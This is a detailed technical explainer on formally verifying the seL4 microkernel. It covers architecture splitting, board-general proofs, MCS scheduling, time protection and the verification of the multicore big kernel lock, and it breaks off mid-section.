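Until a theory is split, the engineers wrap its old proofs in a block that makes every name in `Arch` visible again, and mark the block "FIXME: arch-split". The proofs still pass, but they can use facts specific to one processor. Several such blocks were still in Refine after Kolanski's edit. The new prefixes also broke many refinement proofs that referred to definitions by their full names, so the engineers had to find and replace the old names. Some Isabelle commands do not work inside locales and need a separate workaround. If a theory breaks in an unexpected way, seL4's guide recommends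 talking to someone.

seL4's log for the day before Kolanski's edit has an example of how far a change still spreads. The engineers were adding a capability with which programs on Arm can send software-generated interrupts. The work reached the invariant proofs for three Arm configurations, the security proofs and the proofs about system initialisation. There was even an update to the RISC-V confidentiality proof, for a capability that belongs to Arm.

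#### Making the specific part smaller

Moving a lemma into the Arm-specific part of the proof doesn't make it easier to prove for the next architecture. Brecknell observed that almost all the architecture-specific proofs are about virtual memory, so a generic theory of page tables would remove much of the remaining duplication.

RISC-V suggested a way to get one. Its page tables are the same at every level, so a single function that calls itself can do the whole lookup. In outline:

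```
walk level table address =
    e = the entry in table for this level and address
    if e points to another table:
        walk (level - 1) (that table) address
    otherwise: e
```

This function needs only the page-table entries, not the rest of the kernel's state, so the team could use it both in the specification of what the kernel does and in the statements of properties to prove about the kernel. Brecknell wanted to make the encoding of an entry a parameter, so that x86 and then Arm could share the proofs about `walk`. 32-bit Arm was the hard case because its page tables are irregular.

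The eventual goal was to have one proof of the invariants, one version of Refine, and one abstract specification that takes the page-table structure and the main features as parameters. Brecknell said only "We'll see" about CRefine. That caution seems right, since CRefine follows the C code closely and the C code differs most where the hardware does.

### One proof for many boards

Arch-split does little for someone who wants to run seL4 on a new board with a familiar processor. In 2023 a developer could write the port by following the project's instructions, but then needed a proof engineer to verify it. Klein (2023), in *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs*, estimated that the proof work took between a few days and a few weeks per board. Each board's proof went onto a separate branch of l4v. The first update was usually easy, but maintenance was painful because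 a single check took more than six hours and a break in one branch required repairs in many.

The proofs broke because the specifications contained fixed values for one board, such as where its memory begins. A tool can copy the right values from the C configuration. According to the file history in Brecknell (2023), *cspec*, a script began extracting the physical base address from the C headers in March 2023. Another change introduced the variable `L4V_PLAT`, which selects a board within an architecture. According to seL4's log, with `L4V_ARCH=ARM` and `L4V_PLAT=imx8mm`, the proofs load the configuration for the i.MX8MM and rebuild the specifications to match.

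Klein did not think this was enough. Even if the scripts happened to work for all reasonable values, every new combination of values would still need a full proof run. He proposed to prove the result once for all values that meet stated conditions. In place of a theorem P(187) for one board and P(159) for another, the engineers prove

for every n, if C(n) then P(n),

where C is a condition simple enough for the build system to check. For a physical base address, the conditions might be that it is a multiple of some power of two, lies above one limit and lies below another configured value. Suppose it has to be a multiple of 4,096. Then 0x10000000 is acceptable and 0x10000800 is not, and a computer can establish that in far less than six hours.

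The conditions have to be strong enough for the proof but no stronger. The AArch64 condition that failed on boards with memory starting at address zero was a requirement the proof didn't need.

#### Getting a number through the preprocessor

Keeping a number general is harder in the C proof, because Isabelle reads the code after the preprocessor has run. The kernel source compares an interrupt number with `maxIRQ`, the highest valid one. On a board where that is 187, Isabelle gets

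```
if (hw_irq > 187) ...
```

The name has gone, and with it any way to state a general lemma about it. Klein went through three ways to keep the name. A read-only global variable is simple, but the compiler may not optimise it as well as a literal number. An `enum` constant works only for values of type `int`. The third is a tiny function:

```
static inline word_t maxIRQ(void) { return 187; }
```

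This is unusual C, but the compiler treats the call much like the number itself, and in Isabelle it appears as a function whose value a proof can leave unspecified.

Array sizes cause a further problem. The kernel has a table with one entry per interrupt, so its length is `maxIRQ + 1`. In Isabelle the length of a C array is part of its type. A type may contain the number 188, but it can't contain an expression like `maxIRQ + 1`. Klein described a new Isabelle command for this:

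```
value_type irq_sz = maxIRQ + 1
```

The command calculates 188, creates a type `irq_sz` of that size, and proves that the size equals `maxIRQ + 1`. Later proofs use that equation instead of the number 188. When another board has a different `maxIRQ`, Isabelle recalculates the type and the same scripts apply.

#### Adding a board without proof work

Under Klein's 2023 plan, developers only have to follow the porting instructions. The build checks the conditions and generates the input for the proof. Anyone who wants to be certain can also rerun the proof. A failed check probably indicates a real problem that needs an expert.

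By 2025 the proofs had held for at least one new platform without any involvement from proof engineers, according to the abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2025). The platform was presumably the i.MX93, the only board marked as new on Klein's slides that year.

The phrase "zero verification cost" in the abstract refers to proof work. Someone still has to make sure that the configured values describe the real board. If a developer enters the wrong address for a device, the theorem holds for a board with the device at that address, not for the real one. Klein recommended testing for such mistakes, since they are usually easier to find on actual hardware.

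### Options that add or remove code

Numbers are the easier half. Many options include or omit code, and the preprocessor does this by rearranging text, with no regard for whether the pieces make sense. One condition in the MCS scheduler begins, in simplified form:

```
if (SMP_COND_STATEMENT(core is not the current one ||)
    priority is lower than the current thread's) ...
```

In a multicore kernel the macro inserts its contents, including the "or" sign at the end, and in a single-core kernel it inserts nothing. The part in brackets is not a valid C expression, so it has no sensible meaning before preprocessing.

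Where possible, the engineers replace the preprocessor's `#ifdef` with an ordinary C `if` that tests a constant. Klein's example is hypervisor support on Arm. Isabelle reads both branches in every configuration, so the engineer can write one proof that covers both cases. A kernel built without hypervisor support must still declare the hypervisor functions, but they can be empty because it never calls them. The compiler removes the dead branch, so the binary is the same as before.

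This also makes covering 2⁴⁰ kernels less daunting than it sounds. A function that depends on two options needs at most four cases, however the other 38 are set. Klein thought covering all the kernels looked achievable. But some options change the layout of data as well as the code, and those are harder to treat as two cases of one program. In 2023 Klein passed on a colleague's warning not to promise a single proof that works both with and without floating point. Brecknell had listed the mixed-criticality and multicore options as "impossible".

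### How many boards have a proof?

Most of the work on boards is part of INSPECTA, a project led by Collins Aerospace. INSPECTA falls under PROVERS, a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started in 2024 to make formal methods usable by non-specialist engineers. Proofcraft's task is to make seL4 users less dependent on proof experts. The published coverage figures show rapid progress, though they don't all measure the same thing.

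| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 of 32 (19%) | Platforms on all architectures |
| Start of INSPECTA | 5 of 29 (17%) | Platforms on all architectures, one for each main architecture or mode |
| 2024 summit | 18 of 32 (56%) | "Configs", on all architectures |
| 2025 summit abstract | From 13% to 90% in a year | Arm platforms only |
| 2025 summit talk | 100% | Arm platforms only |
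| April 2026 | 100% | Arm platforms only |

The drop from six to five doesn't mean that a proof was lost. In 2023 Klein counted extra 32-bit Arm boards with proofs on their own branches, such as the i.MX8MM-EVK. The INSPECTA baseline leaves these out, so it has three verified Arm boards out of 22, which gives the 13%. Including the i.MX8MM-EVK and the Odroid XU4 would have made the starting point five of 22, or 23%.

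The rise from 56% to 90% between two summits overstates the progress, because the 90% figure leaves out RISC-V and Intel, where coverage was poor. Klein's 2025 slides show proofs for all 23 Arm boards, one of five RISC-V boards and one of two Intel platforms, which makes 25 of 30, or 83%. The abstract's 90% presumably dates from a few months before the talk.

The 100% that Proofcraft reported in April 2026 can only refer to Arm. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* claims verification support for all Arm platforms and lists work on further platforms and options as ongoing, due to finish in the third quarter of 2027. In July 2026, seL4's *Supported platforms* gave a proof configuration for each of the 27 physical Arm boards, but for only one RISC-V board, the HiFive Unleashed, and for x86 only in 64-bit mode. Excluding the two entries for the QEMU simulator, 29 of 39 entries (74%) had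 a proof configuration.

Five of those Arm boards, including the Raspberry Pi 5, were not on Klein's list ten months earlier. This is better evidence for the method than the percentages, because it suggests that new Arm boards now routinely come with a proof configuration.

A board counts as covered if any proof configuration fits it. The Sabre Lite and the TK1-SOM therefore count equally, even though the Sabre Lite has the full set of proofs and the TK1-SOM has only functional correctness, because its only proof configuration is the 32-bit hypervisor one.

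### What is still outside the proof

Covering every board still leaves many options unverified, including multicore, the fast path on RISC-V and x86-64, and the other exclusions described earlier. According to seL4's list, no verified configuration includes the debugging or profiling interfaces.

The engineers are adding support for some options to verified builds one at a time. Since version 15.0.0, released on 31 March 2026, verified builds can use `KernelAllowSMCCalls`, which lets programs on Arm call the board's secure firmware (seL4, 2026).

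Work on the later 17.0.0 release focused on fixing problems in unverified configurations and auditing code that verified configurations include but the proofs don't cover. Some of the changes affect security, and the seL4 Foundation recommended that users upgrade. It credited the AI company Anthropic with reporting some of the problems.

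## What happens when a change reaches the whole kernel?

A feature is easy to verify when only a few functions write the data it adds, because `crunch` can usually prove automatically that all the other functions leave that data unchanged. Verification takes more work when a change alters something most of the kernel relies on, such as the rule for which threads may run. McInerney described MCS as "a large, invasive change", in contrast to two earlier features, bound notifications and the bitfield scheduler.

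### Changes that stayed contained

Threads in seL4 can exchange messages or send bare signals through objects called notifications, for example when an interrupt arrives. A thread can wait for only one thing at a time, so a server waiting for a message would not be woken by a signal from its device. Binding a notification to the server's thread lets a signal wake it even during that wait.

The feature adds a pointer from the thread to the notification and another back. With only one pointer, the kernel could delete the thread and leave the notification pointing to memory that it later reused. The invariants already required references between objects to be traceable in both directions, so the engineers could extend that rule to one more kind of reference. The new proof arguments mainly concerned binding, unbinding, deletion and signal delivery.

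The bitfield scheduler speeds up the search for the next thread. With 256 priorities, the original scheduler might check 255 empty queues before finding a thread. The bitfield has one bit per queue, which is 1 exactly when the queue contains a thread. On a 32-bit processor these bits fill eight words, and a ninth word records which of the eight are non-zero.

Suppose the only runnable threads have priorities 40 and 77. Priority 40 is bit 8 of word 1, and priority 77 is bit 13 of word 2. The kernel finds the highest non-zero word, which is word 2, and the highest 1 in that word, which is bit 13. It then calculates 2 × 32 + 13 = 77. It needs no loop because processors can find the highest 1 in a word very quickly.

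The same thread runs as before, so the change didn't affect what the abstract specification has to describe. Refine and CRefine needed work, including an invariant that every bit agrees with its queue. If a bit were wrongly 0, the kernel would ignore a runnable thread. But only the code that adds threads to queues or removes them can break this invariant. There seems to be no published figure for the effort either feature took.

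#### Runtime domain schedules

Until 2026, the schedule for seL4's domains was a C file that developers compiled into the kernel. Giving a verified kernel binary a new schedule invalidated the verification, and a system couldn't switch between modes, such as an aircraft on the ground and in flight. *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, September 2025) proposed letting programs set the schedule while the system runs.

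The new design keeps the kernel's existing array of schedule entries but allows it to hold several schedules, with the pair (0, 0) marking the end of each:

```
index     0        1        2        3        4        5
entry  (1, 50)  (2, 50)   (0, 0)   (1, 5)   (2, 5)   (0, 0)
```

Each pair gives a domain and a duration in timer ticks. If the start index is 0, the kernel runs domain 1 for 50 ticks, then domain 2 for 50, and returns to index 0 when it reaches the end marker. Proofcraft suggests using long slices like these while virtual machines boot. A program holding the domain capability can then set the start index to 3, and the kernel immediately switches to five-tick slices.

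If the start index were 2, the kernel would find an end marker, return to the start and find the same marker again, with no domain to run. One new invariant therefore requires the entry at the start index to have a non-zero duration. To preserve it, the kernel rejects any request to move the start index to an end marker or to turn the current start entry into one. The other invariants keep the start index and the current position below the last entry, which is reserved as an end marker, and require any entry with duration 0 to also have domain 0.

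Klein and colleagues chose this design partly for its low impact on the proof. They considered letting an empty schedule mean "stay in this domain", but the kernel would then have had to check additional state every time it reduced the domain's remaining time. A schedule with one entry lasting several years has the same effect. An edit to an entry in the running schedule takes effect only when the kernel next reaches that entry. If it took effect immediately, the current entry might already have run longer than its new duration.

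The most radical option was to remove domain scheduling from the kernel and leave it to user programs. This would have invalidated the confidentiality theorem, because isolation would no longer have been a property of seL4.

The confidentiality proof already assumed that no program holds the domain capability once the system is set up. Klein and colleagues expected the proof to carry over fully to systems that still meet this assumption. If a controller keeps the capability so that it can change modes later, the system violates the assumption and the existing theorem would not directly apply.

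Proofcraft delivered the implementation and proof in seL4 15.0.0. According to seL4's release notes, the change required users with a custom schedule file to replace it with initialisation code or use the equivalent feature in a framework.

### MCS changes what it means to be runnable

In the classic kernel, each thread has a priority and a time slice. A high-priority thread that never stops can keep every lower-priority thread from running. This is a serious problem if, for example, an untrusted network driver needs a high priority to respond quickly but shares the processor with a critical control loop.

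MCS replaces the time slice with a scheduling context, a kernel object that represents a right to processor time. A thread without one cannot run. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) describes a scheduling context's two main settings, a period and a budget no larger than the period. With a budget of 2 milliseconds and a period of 10 milliseconds, the driver can respond immediately but can use only about a fifth of the processor.

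MCS changes invariants throughout the kernel. The scheduler redesign described earlier introduced the rule that every thread in the ready queue can run. Under MCS, a thread that is not waiting for anything might still be unable to run because it has no scheduling context or has used up its budget. All code that adds threads to the ready queue therefore has to meet a stronger condition, and threads waiting for more time need their own queue.

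The other new object is the reply object, which records which thread is waiting for a reply. When a client calls server A, which has no scheduling context of its own, the client's scheduling context passes to A, so A runs on the client's time. If A then calls server B in the same way, the scheduling context passes to B. Two reply objects record the route back. The scheduling context returns to A when B replies, and to the client when A replies. If someone deletes a thread or a reply object in the middle of the chain, the kernel has to keep the remaining links consistent.

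MCS added about 15% more code, by McInerney's count, including new system calls and many other new functions. Many existing functions also became much longer. The interface changed too. On x86, for example, only one register was left for message contents because the reply object also had to be stored, according to seL4's notes on an MCS pre-release.

#### Merging refills

A thread often uses its budget in pieces. Each piece comes back one period after the thread used it, and the kernel records it as a refill, with an amount of time and the moment at which it becomes available. Suppose a thread has a budget of 60 microseconds (µs) and a period of 1,000 µs. It runs for 8 µs at time 0, 7 µs at time 200, 25 µs at time 400 and 20 µs at time 600. Its refills are then:

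| Available at | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (µs) | 8 | 7 | 25 | 20 |

The head refill, the one at the front, may be too small to use. The kernel's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest it can take between entry and exit. A thread must be able to leave the kernel and enter it again within its budget, and each of these steps can take up to one WCET. The head refill must therefore contain at least twice the WCET. If the WCET is 10 µs, the minimum is 20 µs, and a head refill of 8 µs could run out before the kernel finished its own work.

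McInerney describes the solution as a loop that merges refills until the head is large enough:

```
while the head refill is less than 2 × WCET:
    remove the head refill
    add its amount to the next refill, which becomes the head
```

In the example, the first pass combines 8 and 7 into 15, which is still too small. The second adds 25 to make 40, so the loop stops with refills of 40 and 20. The thread still has 60 µs in total, but has to wait until about time 1,400 for the first part.

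Suppose the total budget is only 18 µs, in refills of 8, 7 and 3. Two passes merge these into one refill of 18 µs. This is below the minimum, so the loop continues, but there is no next refill to merge with.

Each pass removes one refill, so the loop can run out of refills only if the whole budget is less than 20 µs. To prove that the loop terminates properly, the engineers need to know that the refills add up to the budget and that the budget is at least twice the WCET. The loop can't ensure this minimum budget itself, so the minimum became a system-wide invariant that must hold for every scheduling context whenever the kernel might run the loop. The call that configures a scheduling context must reject smaller budgets, and every operation that splits, moves or merges refills must preserve their total.

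The total also helps with overflow, another concern McInerney raised. A sum of refills can never exceed the budget, so the sum fits in a machine word if the budget does.

The WCET is a configured number, and the functional correctness proof doesn't show that the real kernel meets it. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) analysed the verified MCS kernel for RISC-V, which has just over 11,000 lines. Their tool can process the whole kernel, but its result of about 21 million cycles rests on placeholder values for instruction times and loop lengths. Some loops, including those over MCS's sorted queues, have no fixed bound because their length depends on how many objects a system creates. The analysis will need either a bound that varies with the system or more points at which the kernel can stop partway through.

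#### From a list to a ring buffer

The abstract specification stores refills in a list. The C code uses a ring buffer, a fixed array in which the slot after the last one is slot 0. The code can therefore remove the first refill by moving the head index, without copying the others.

Here is the merging example in a five-slot buffer, with the head starting at slot 3. Bracketed values are left over from earlier and no longer count.

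| | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Head | Abstract list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 20 | (0) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8, 7, 25, 20 |
| After one merge | 25 | 20 | (0) | (8) | 15 | 4 | 15, 25, 20 |
| After two merges | 40 | 20 | (0) | (8) | (15) | 0 | 40, 20 |

The refinement relation defines the list as the contents of the buffer slots read in order from the head, one slot per refill, continuing from slot 0 after slot 4. The engineers must prove that each buffer operation has the same effect as the corresponding list operation. For a merge, they must show that moving the head removes exactly the first element and that writing to the new head slot changes only the element that is now first.

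This holds only if two further invariants hold, namely that the head index is always a real slot and that there are never more refills than slots. If the count were six in a buffer of five slots, the relation would read one slot twice, and a single write would change two elements of the list. Without the minimum budget, the loop could also move the head past the last refill to a leftover value and add to that value, giving the thread time it was never entitled to.

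### Two sets of proofs

The classic kernel stayed in use while the MCS proof was in progress, so the engineers maintained proofs for both. Kolanski, Andronick and Klein (2022) pointed out in *seL4® verification roadmap* that, besides requiring extra repairs after each kernel change, this made improvements to the proof framework hard to use on the MCS branch without duplicating work. At that point, MCS proof work was under way for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V.

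The work moved down the layers of the proof, from the abstract invariants to Refine and then CRefine. In 2022, there was funding to start the C proof but not to finish it. A donation from the company XCalibyte later paid for the framework of CRefine, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*. The framework set out the hierarchy of theorems about the kernel's roughly 500 C functions. Engineers can then divide up the work, because a proof about one function needs only the statements of the theorems about the functions it calls.

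Proofcraft completed the C proof for RISC-V in June 2026, about four years after the roadmap. This interval is a poor measure of the difficulty because part of it was spent finding funding. Proofcraft says the verification took considerable effort but gives no figure in person-years. The AArch64 port is part of DARPA's PROVERS programme.

Under the roadmap, MCS is to become the default once it has all the proofs the classic kernel has, which would end the need to maintain two sets of proofs. That is still some way off, because MCS has no security proofs and no proof about the binary. Confidentiality may be particularly hard to prove because the existing theorem relies on the domain scheduler, and how best to combine that with MCS has been an open question. One possibility is to run MCS separately inside each domain, but the usual methods for checking whether threads will meet their deadlines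 don't fit such a system.

### Time protection turns reads into writes

seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover timing. Suppose program S fills a cache with its own data and then program T runs. If T uses enough memory, it pushes some of S's data out of the cache. When S next reads that data, the delay reveals something about what T did, even though the two programs share no memory.

Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms to prevent information from leaking between domains through timing. The kernel divides the large outer caches between domains. It can't divide the small caches and other state inside the processor core, so it clears them at each domain switch, then waits until a fixed time so that how long the clearing took doesn't leak information. The processor has to support this clearing. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* reports that tests on x86 and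 Arm processors found state that software could not clear, but that an open-source RISC-V design now has the necessary instruction.

The kernel also uses caches, so when it handles a system call for T, it must not access memory in S's part of the cache. The proof therefore has to account for which addresses the kernel accesses, including those it only reads.

In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) added a set of touched addresses to the abstract specification. They couldn't use the exact sequence of accesses because compilers and processors reorder them. Whenever the specification fetches a kernel object, it adds all of the object's addresses to the set, even if the kernel needs only one field. The main property to prove is that the set stays within the current domain's share of memory, in which case the order of the accesses doesn't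 matter.

The difficulty is that a read now changes the state of the model. Consider a proof about this code:

```
read the priority of thread p, and ignore it
read the priority of thread q
```

Previously, an engineer could drop the first line because it didn't affect the state. Now the first line adds p's addresses to the set, so the two versions can end in different states. A lemma stating that a function leaves the state unchanged becomes false if the function reads an object. Buckley and colleagues found hundreds of lemmas that depended on this property, even though the kernel still behaved the same way for its users.

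#### The 2023 mitigation

Buckley and colleagues kept as much as possible out of the existing proof by putting caches, clearing and elapsed time into a separate model and adding only the set of touched addresses to seL4's own specification. They proved that the separate model has no timing leaks of the kind they considered if a kernel tracks its addresses correctly, meets the security conditions and switches domains properly. They had not yet proved that seL4 meets these three requirements.

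The team replaced "changes nothing" in the broken lemmas with "changes nothing except the touched-address set". Many invariants don't mention the set, so a function that changes only the set preserves them. For example, reading a thread's priority cannot affect `valid_idle`, the invariant about the idle thread. The team built tools to identify such functions and properties and prove the resulting lemmas automatically.

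This saved many old arguments but left much to repair. The specification treated an access to any address outside the set as a failure, so the refinement proofs would have to show that the kernel had recorded every address before using it. Buckley and colleagues had not made significant progress on those proofs when they published.

The work also simplified the kernel code. For instance, an earlier prototype copied the kernel's stack at each domain switch, but the team realised that its contents were always the same at that point, so the copy was unnecessary. In a test of one timing channel, the simplified version leaked no measurable information.

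#### The 2026 redesign

*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports that the original plan still had more than 685 unfixed breakages by June 2026. The kernel's C code also accesses addresses that don't appear in the abstract specification, and checking every access in the C code was hard across the whole kernel.

The redesign starts from a fixed set of permitted addresses instead of recording addresses as the kernel runs, and it adds an invariant that references to kernel objects never point outside that set. Suppose the permitted range is 0x1000 to 0x1FFF. If a thread at 0x1200 refers to a message endpoint at 0x1800, the kernel can follow that reference safely. If every other reference also stays within the range, the kernel cannot leave it by following references, so there is no need to record each step.

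Reading an object in the abstract specification therefore leaves the state unchanged again, so the old lemmas about reads still hold. The checks on individual accesses move to the C code, where the refinement proof must show that the invariant makes them pass. In the seL4 Summit abstracts, Sison says the rethink eliminated the main cause of the breakages.

The new invariant still has to hold for every kernel operation, so the redesign replaces a large proof repair with a large new proof. This is probably better, since a new invariant leaves existing theorems intact and engineers can prove it one operation at a time. In June 2026, the proof of the invariant for the abstract specification was in progress, and refinement was the next step.

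All of this assumes that domains never communicate. If A may send B a signal but B must not reveal anything to A, the kernel has to write to B's memory while working for A. The time this takes can depend on what B has been doing, and so leak information to A. Buckley and colleagues expected such signals to need a more complex proof of the domain switch and a separate kernel interface, partly to avoid slowing down the existing one.

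## Why does the single-core proof not hold for multicore seL4?

MCS and time protection required changes to many invariants, but in the proof a kernel call was still a single step from one state to the next. A kernel call is no longer a single step when a second core is running.

*seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) describes how the proof models a single-core machine. A program runs in user mode until it makes a system call or an interrupt arrives. The kernel then responds in kernel mode, and a program runs again. The model treats each response as atomic, meaning that nothing else changes the kernel's memory during the response.

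This assumption is reasonable on one core because seL4 ignores interrupts except at the stopping points in long operations. *An Evaluation of Coarse-Grained Locking for Multicore Microkernels* (Elphinstone, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2016) explains that the assumption also holds at those points. If an interrupt is waiting, the kernel exits and restarts the operation later, so a long deletion becomes several atomic calls.

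The usual rule for combining proofs about two pieces of code depends on atomicity. Suppose an engineer has proved {P} f {Q} and {Q} g {R}. If P holds and f runs, followed by g, then R holds at the end because Q is still true when g starts. But if another core can write to the same memory after f finishes, Q may no longer be true when g starts. Checking every possible order of events is impractical, since two kernel calls of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

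### Three kinds of concurrency

Lewis separates the interference on a multicore machine according to who is interfering with whom.

User programs on different cores can interfere with each other. For example, if two programs each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5, both can read 5 before either writes 6, so one addition is lost. This is not a kernel error, and Lewis treats such interference as outside the kernel proof, but a proof about a whole system must account for it.

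A user program can also interfere with the kernel while the kernel is running. The single-core proof allows for programs changing their own memory in any way, but only when the kernel isn't running. Suppose the kernel reads a message length of 4 from a program's buffer, checks that it is below the limit, and then reads the length again to decide how much to copy. On a second core, another thread of the same program could change the 4 to 5,000 between the two reads. The kernel would be safe if it read the length once and kept its own copy. A multicore proof therefore has to show that the kernel never relies on anything a program can change while the kernel is running.

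Finally, two cores can run kernel code at once, and code that is correct when it runs alone can then fail. Say thread A is waiting in a queue, core 0 is adding thread B, and core 1 is adding thread C. Both cores find that A is last. Core 0 links B after A, then core 1 overwrites that link with one to C. B is now marked as waiting but is in no queue, so the kernel may never wake it.

Multicore seL4 prevents this last kind with a lock, while the static multikernel that Proofcraft is pursuing prevents it by giving each core its own kernel data. At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Riverside Research presented another approach, a prototype with remote system calls, presumably so that one core can run the kernel on behalf of the others.

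### One lock around the kernel

In seL4's SMP (symmetric multiprocessing) configuration, all cores share one kernel and its data. A core must hold the big kernel lock to run the main part of the kernel, and other cores must wait to enter. *For a microkernel, a big lock is fine* (Peters, Danis and colleagues, 2015) argues that one lock is enough for cores that share a cache, because seL4's system calls are short. seL4 6.0.0 added SMP support for 32-bit Arm, which uses the same lock as x86 and was tested on the Sabre board with up to four cores.

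The lock required few other changes. Elphinstone and colleagues gave each core its own idle thread, scheduler queues and pointer to the current thread. A thread moves to another core only if a user program requests it.

The SMP kernel has no proof, and serious bugs turn up in it. In July 2024, seL4 (2024) announced a fix for one such bug in the Arm version with hypervisor support. A program could crash the kernel by sending an interrupt to a virtual CPU that belonged to no thread, which made the kernel follow a null pointer. The functional correctness proof rules out that kind of failure in verified configurations.

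The lock removes most of the interference between kernel calls, since only one core at a time runs the code that the proof is about. The old proof still doesn't hold, because the lock can't stop user programs from running on the other cores, and some kernel code runs without it.

### Code outside the lock

A core must enter the kernel before it can acquire the lock, so the code that saves the program's registers on entry runs without it. The code that restores them on exit also runs without the lock. Elphinstone and colleagues found that this breaks an invariant used in the verification. On one core, the kernel can change or delete any thread control block or page table except those of the current thread, because nothing else is using them. On several cores, this is not true even for a core that holds the lock, because another core may be using them without it.

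Suppose core 0 holds the lock and deletes thread T, which is running on core 1. The kernel then reuses T's memory for a page table. When an interrupt arrives on core 1, the entry code there still depends on T's control block and page table, so core 1 uses the reused memory before it reaches the lock.

Core 0 can't inspect core 1's registers to check whether core 1 is using T. It therefore sends core 1 an inter-processor interrupt, a signal from one core to another, and waits. Core 1 switches to its idle thread, whose control block and page table are permanent, and replies. Core 0 deletes T only after core 1 replies. Since core 0 holds the lock throughout, core 1 has to switch threads and reply without holding it.

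*Formal Model of a Multi-Core Kernel-based System* (Andronick, Morgan and Klein, 2018) reports a proof about this procedure. The model is about 100 lines long and contains little more than the locking and the deletion. In the model, a core stops waiting for the lock when an inter-processor interrupt arrives. Otherwise, core 0 could be waiting for core 1's reply while core 1 waited for the lock that core 0 held.

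The team proved that two cores never run the locked part of the kernel at the same time and that every core's registers always point to valid objects, whatever the user programs do. The proof took about 1.5 person-months and 850 lines, compared with about 32,000 lines for the single-core kernel's invariants. It is encouraging evidence for the design, but it does not cover the C code, and the model omits nearly everything the kernel does while holding the lock.

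### The lock algorithm

The lock is a concurrent program, and if it lets two cores in at once, everything that depends on it fails. seL4 uses a CLH lock, named after Craig, Landin and Hagersten. Colvin, Hayes and colleagues verified the algorithm in Isabelle/HOL in *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures* (2024).

Each core has a node, which is a small record marked either Pending or Granted, and there is one spare. A shared pointer called `tail` identifies the last node in the queue. In outline:

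```
acquire:
    mark my node Pending
    prev = tail and tail = my node     (one atomic swap)
    wait until prev is marked Granted

release:
    mark my node Granted
    keep prev as my node for next time
```

Suppose core 0 has node A, core 1 has node B, and the spare is S.

| Event | S | A | B | tail | Lock holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Granted | Not in use | Not in use | S | None |
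| Core 0 calls acquire | Granted | Pending | Not in use | A | Core 0 |
| Core 1 calls acquire | Granted | Pending | Pending | B | Core 0 |
| Core 0 calls release | Granted | Granted | Pending | B | Core 1 |
| Core 1 calls release | Granted | Granted | Granted | B | None |

Core 0 takes the lock at once because the node ahead of it, S, says Granted. Core 1 waits for A to change.

After releasing the lock, core 0 keeps S and leaves A behind. If core 0 instead kept A and immediately requested the lock again, it could mark A Pending before core 1 had read A's Granted state. Core 1 would then be waiting for A and core 0 for B, and neither would ever get the lock.

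#### Assumptions and promises

Colvin and colleagues used rely/guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones developed in the 1980s. It adds two conditions to the usual {P} f {Q}. The rely R limits what other cores may do while f runs, and the guarantee G limits what f may do to them. An engineer proves each core's code separately, assuming only its rely about the other cores, and then checks that every core's guarantee satisfies the others' relies.

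For the lock, each core relies on the others not to change its nodes, add it to the queue, remove it from the queue or move it further back. Each core guarantees the same to the others.

The proof can use an intermediate fact only if the fact stays true under every step the rely allows other cores to take. It can use "core 1 is in the queue" because no other core can remove core 1, but not "core 1 is second in the queue", because core 0 may release the lock at any moment and make core 1 first.

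The queue in these statements is a variable that Colvin and colleagues added only for the proof, along with a record of which node each core has reserved. Their main invariant requires every waiting core's own node to be Pending and the node ahead of the whole queue to be Granted. A waiting core's `prev` is therefore Granted exactly when that core is at the front of the queue, so a core leaves the waiting loop only when it holds the lock.

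#### Memory operations out of order

The argument so far assumes that each line takes effect before the next one, but modern processors don't always work that way. If two operations use different parts of memory, a processor may carry them out in either order to save time. This doesn't change the result of a program running alone, but the second change may become visible to another core before the first. A processor's memory model defines which reorderings it allows.

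Arm's memory model allows a core to do the swap in `acquire` before it marks its own node Pending. Suppose core 0's node still says Granted from its last use:

1. Core 0 swaps its node into the queue, finds the previous node Granted, and takes the lock.
2. Core 1 swaps its own node in and looks at core 0's, which still says Granted.
3. Core 1 takes the lock as well.

Both cores are now in the kernel. The code has to force the processor to mark the node before the swap.

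Colvin and colleagues analysed the other operations in the same way. They treated any two that the processor may reorder as two small programs running in parallel, so that rely/guarantee reasoning could cover both orders. Inside `acquire`, the only other pair that mattered was saving `prev` for later and starting to wait, and the proof holds in either order. Both lines of `release` use the core's node pointer, so the processor keeps them in order.

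The lock also needs a fence at the end of `acquire` and another at the start of `release`. A fence makes the processor complete earlier memory operations before it begins later ones. Without the first fence, a core could read a scheduler queue before it had the lock, and then act on an old value. The final theorem shows that the algorithm works as a lock on Arm with the fences and the ordering constraint on the swap. Colvin and colleagues say essentially the same reasoning applies to x86 and RISC-V.

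#### What the lock proof leaves out

The theorem shows that a core never moves backwards in the queue, which is a step towards proving that a waiting core eventually gets the lock, but it doesn't prove that. It also leaves out the interrupt handling mixed into the kernel's waiting code, although the deletion procedure depends on a waiting core being able to respond to an interrupt.

The proof covers code written in a C-like notation and treats the swap as one indivisible action. On Arm, the kernel builds the swap by hand from special load and store instructions, according to the forum discussion *Why does the CLH lock not use GCC for ARM atomics?*. Someone would have to show that this code implements the atomic swap in the proof.

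The lock proof's biggest omission is the kernel itself. A lock protects data only if every core calls `acquire` before changing the data and `release` afterwards, and the lock proof can't show that the kernel does this. *Rely-Guarantee Extensions and Locks* (Colvin, Heiner and colleagues, 2026) has since presented an improved Isabelle library for proofs like this one, with three other queue locks as examples.

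### Adding interference to the specifications

The existing specifications have no way to express that another core did something halfway through a kernel call. In *A Concurrency Model for seL4*, Klein (2018) set out a replacement for the type of a kernel operation. In outline:

```
Sequential:  state ⇒ (set of (value, final state), failure flag)

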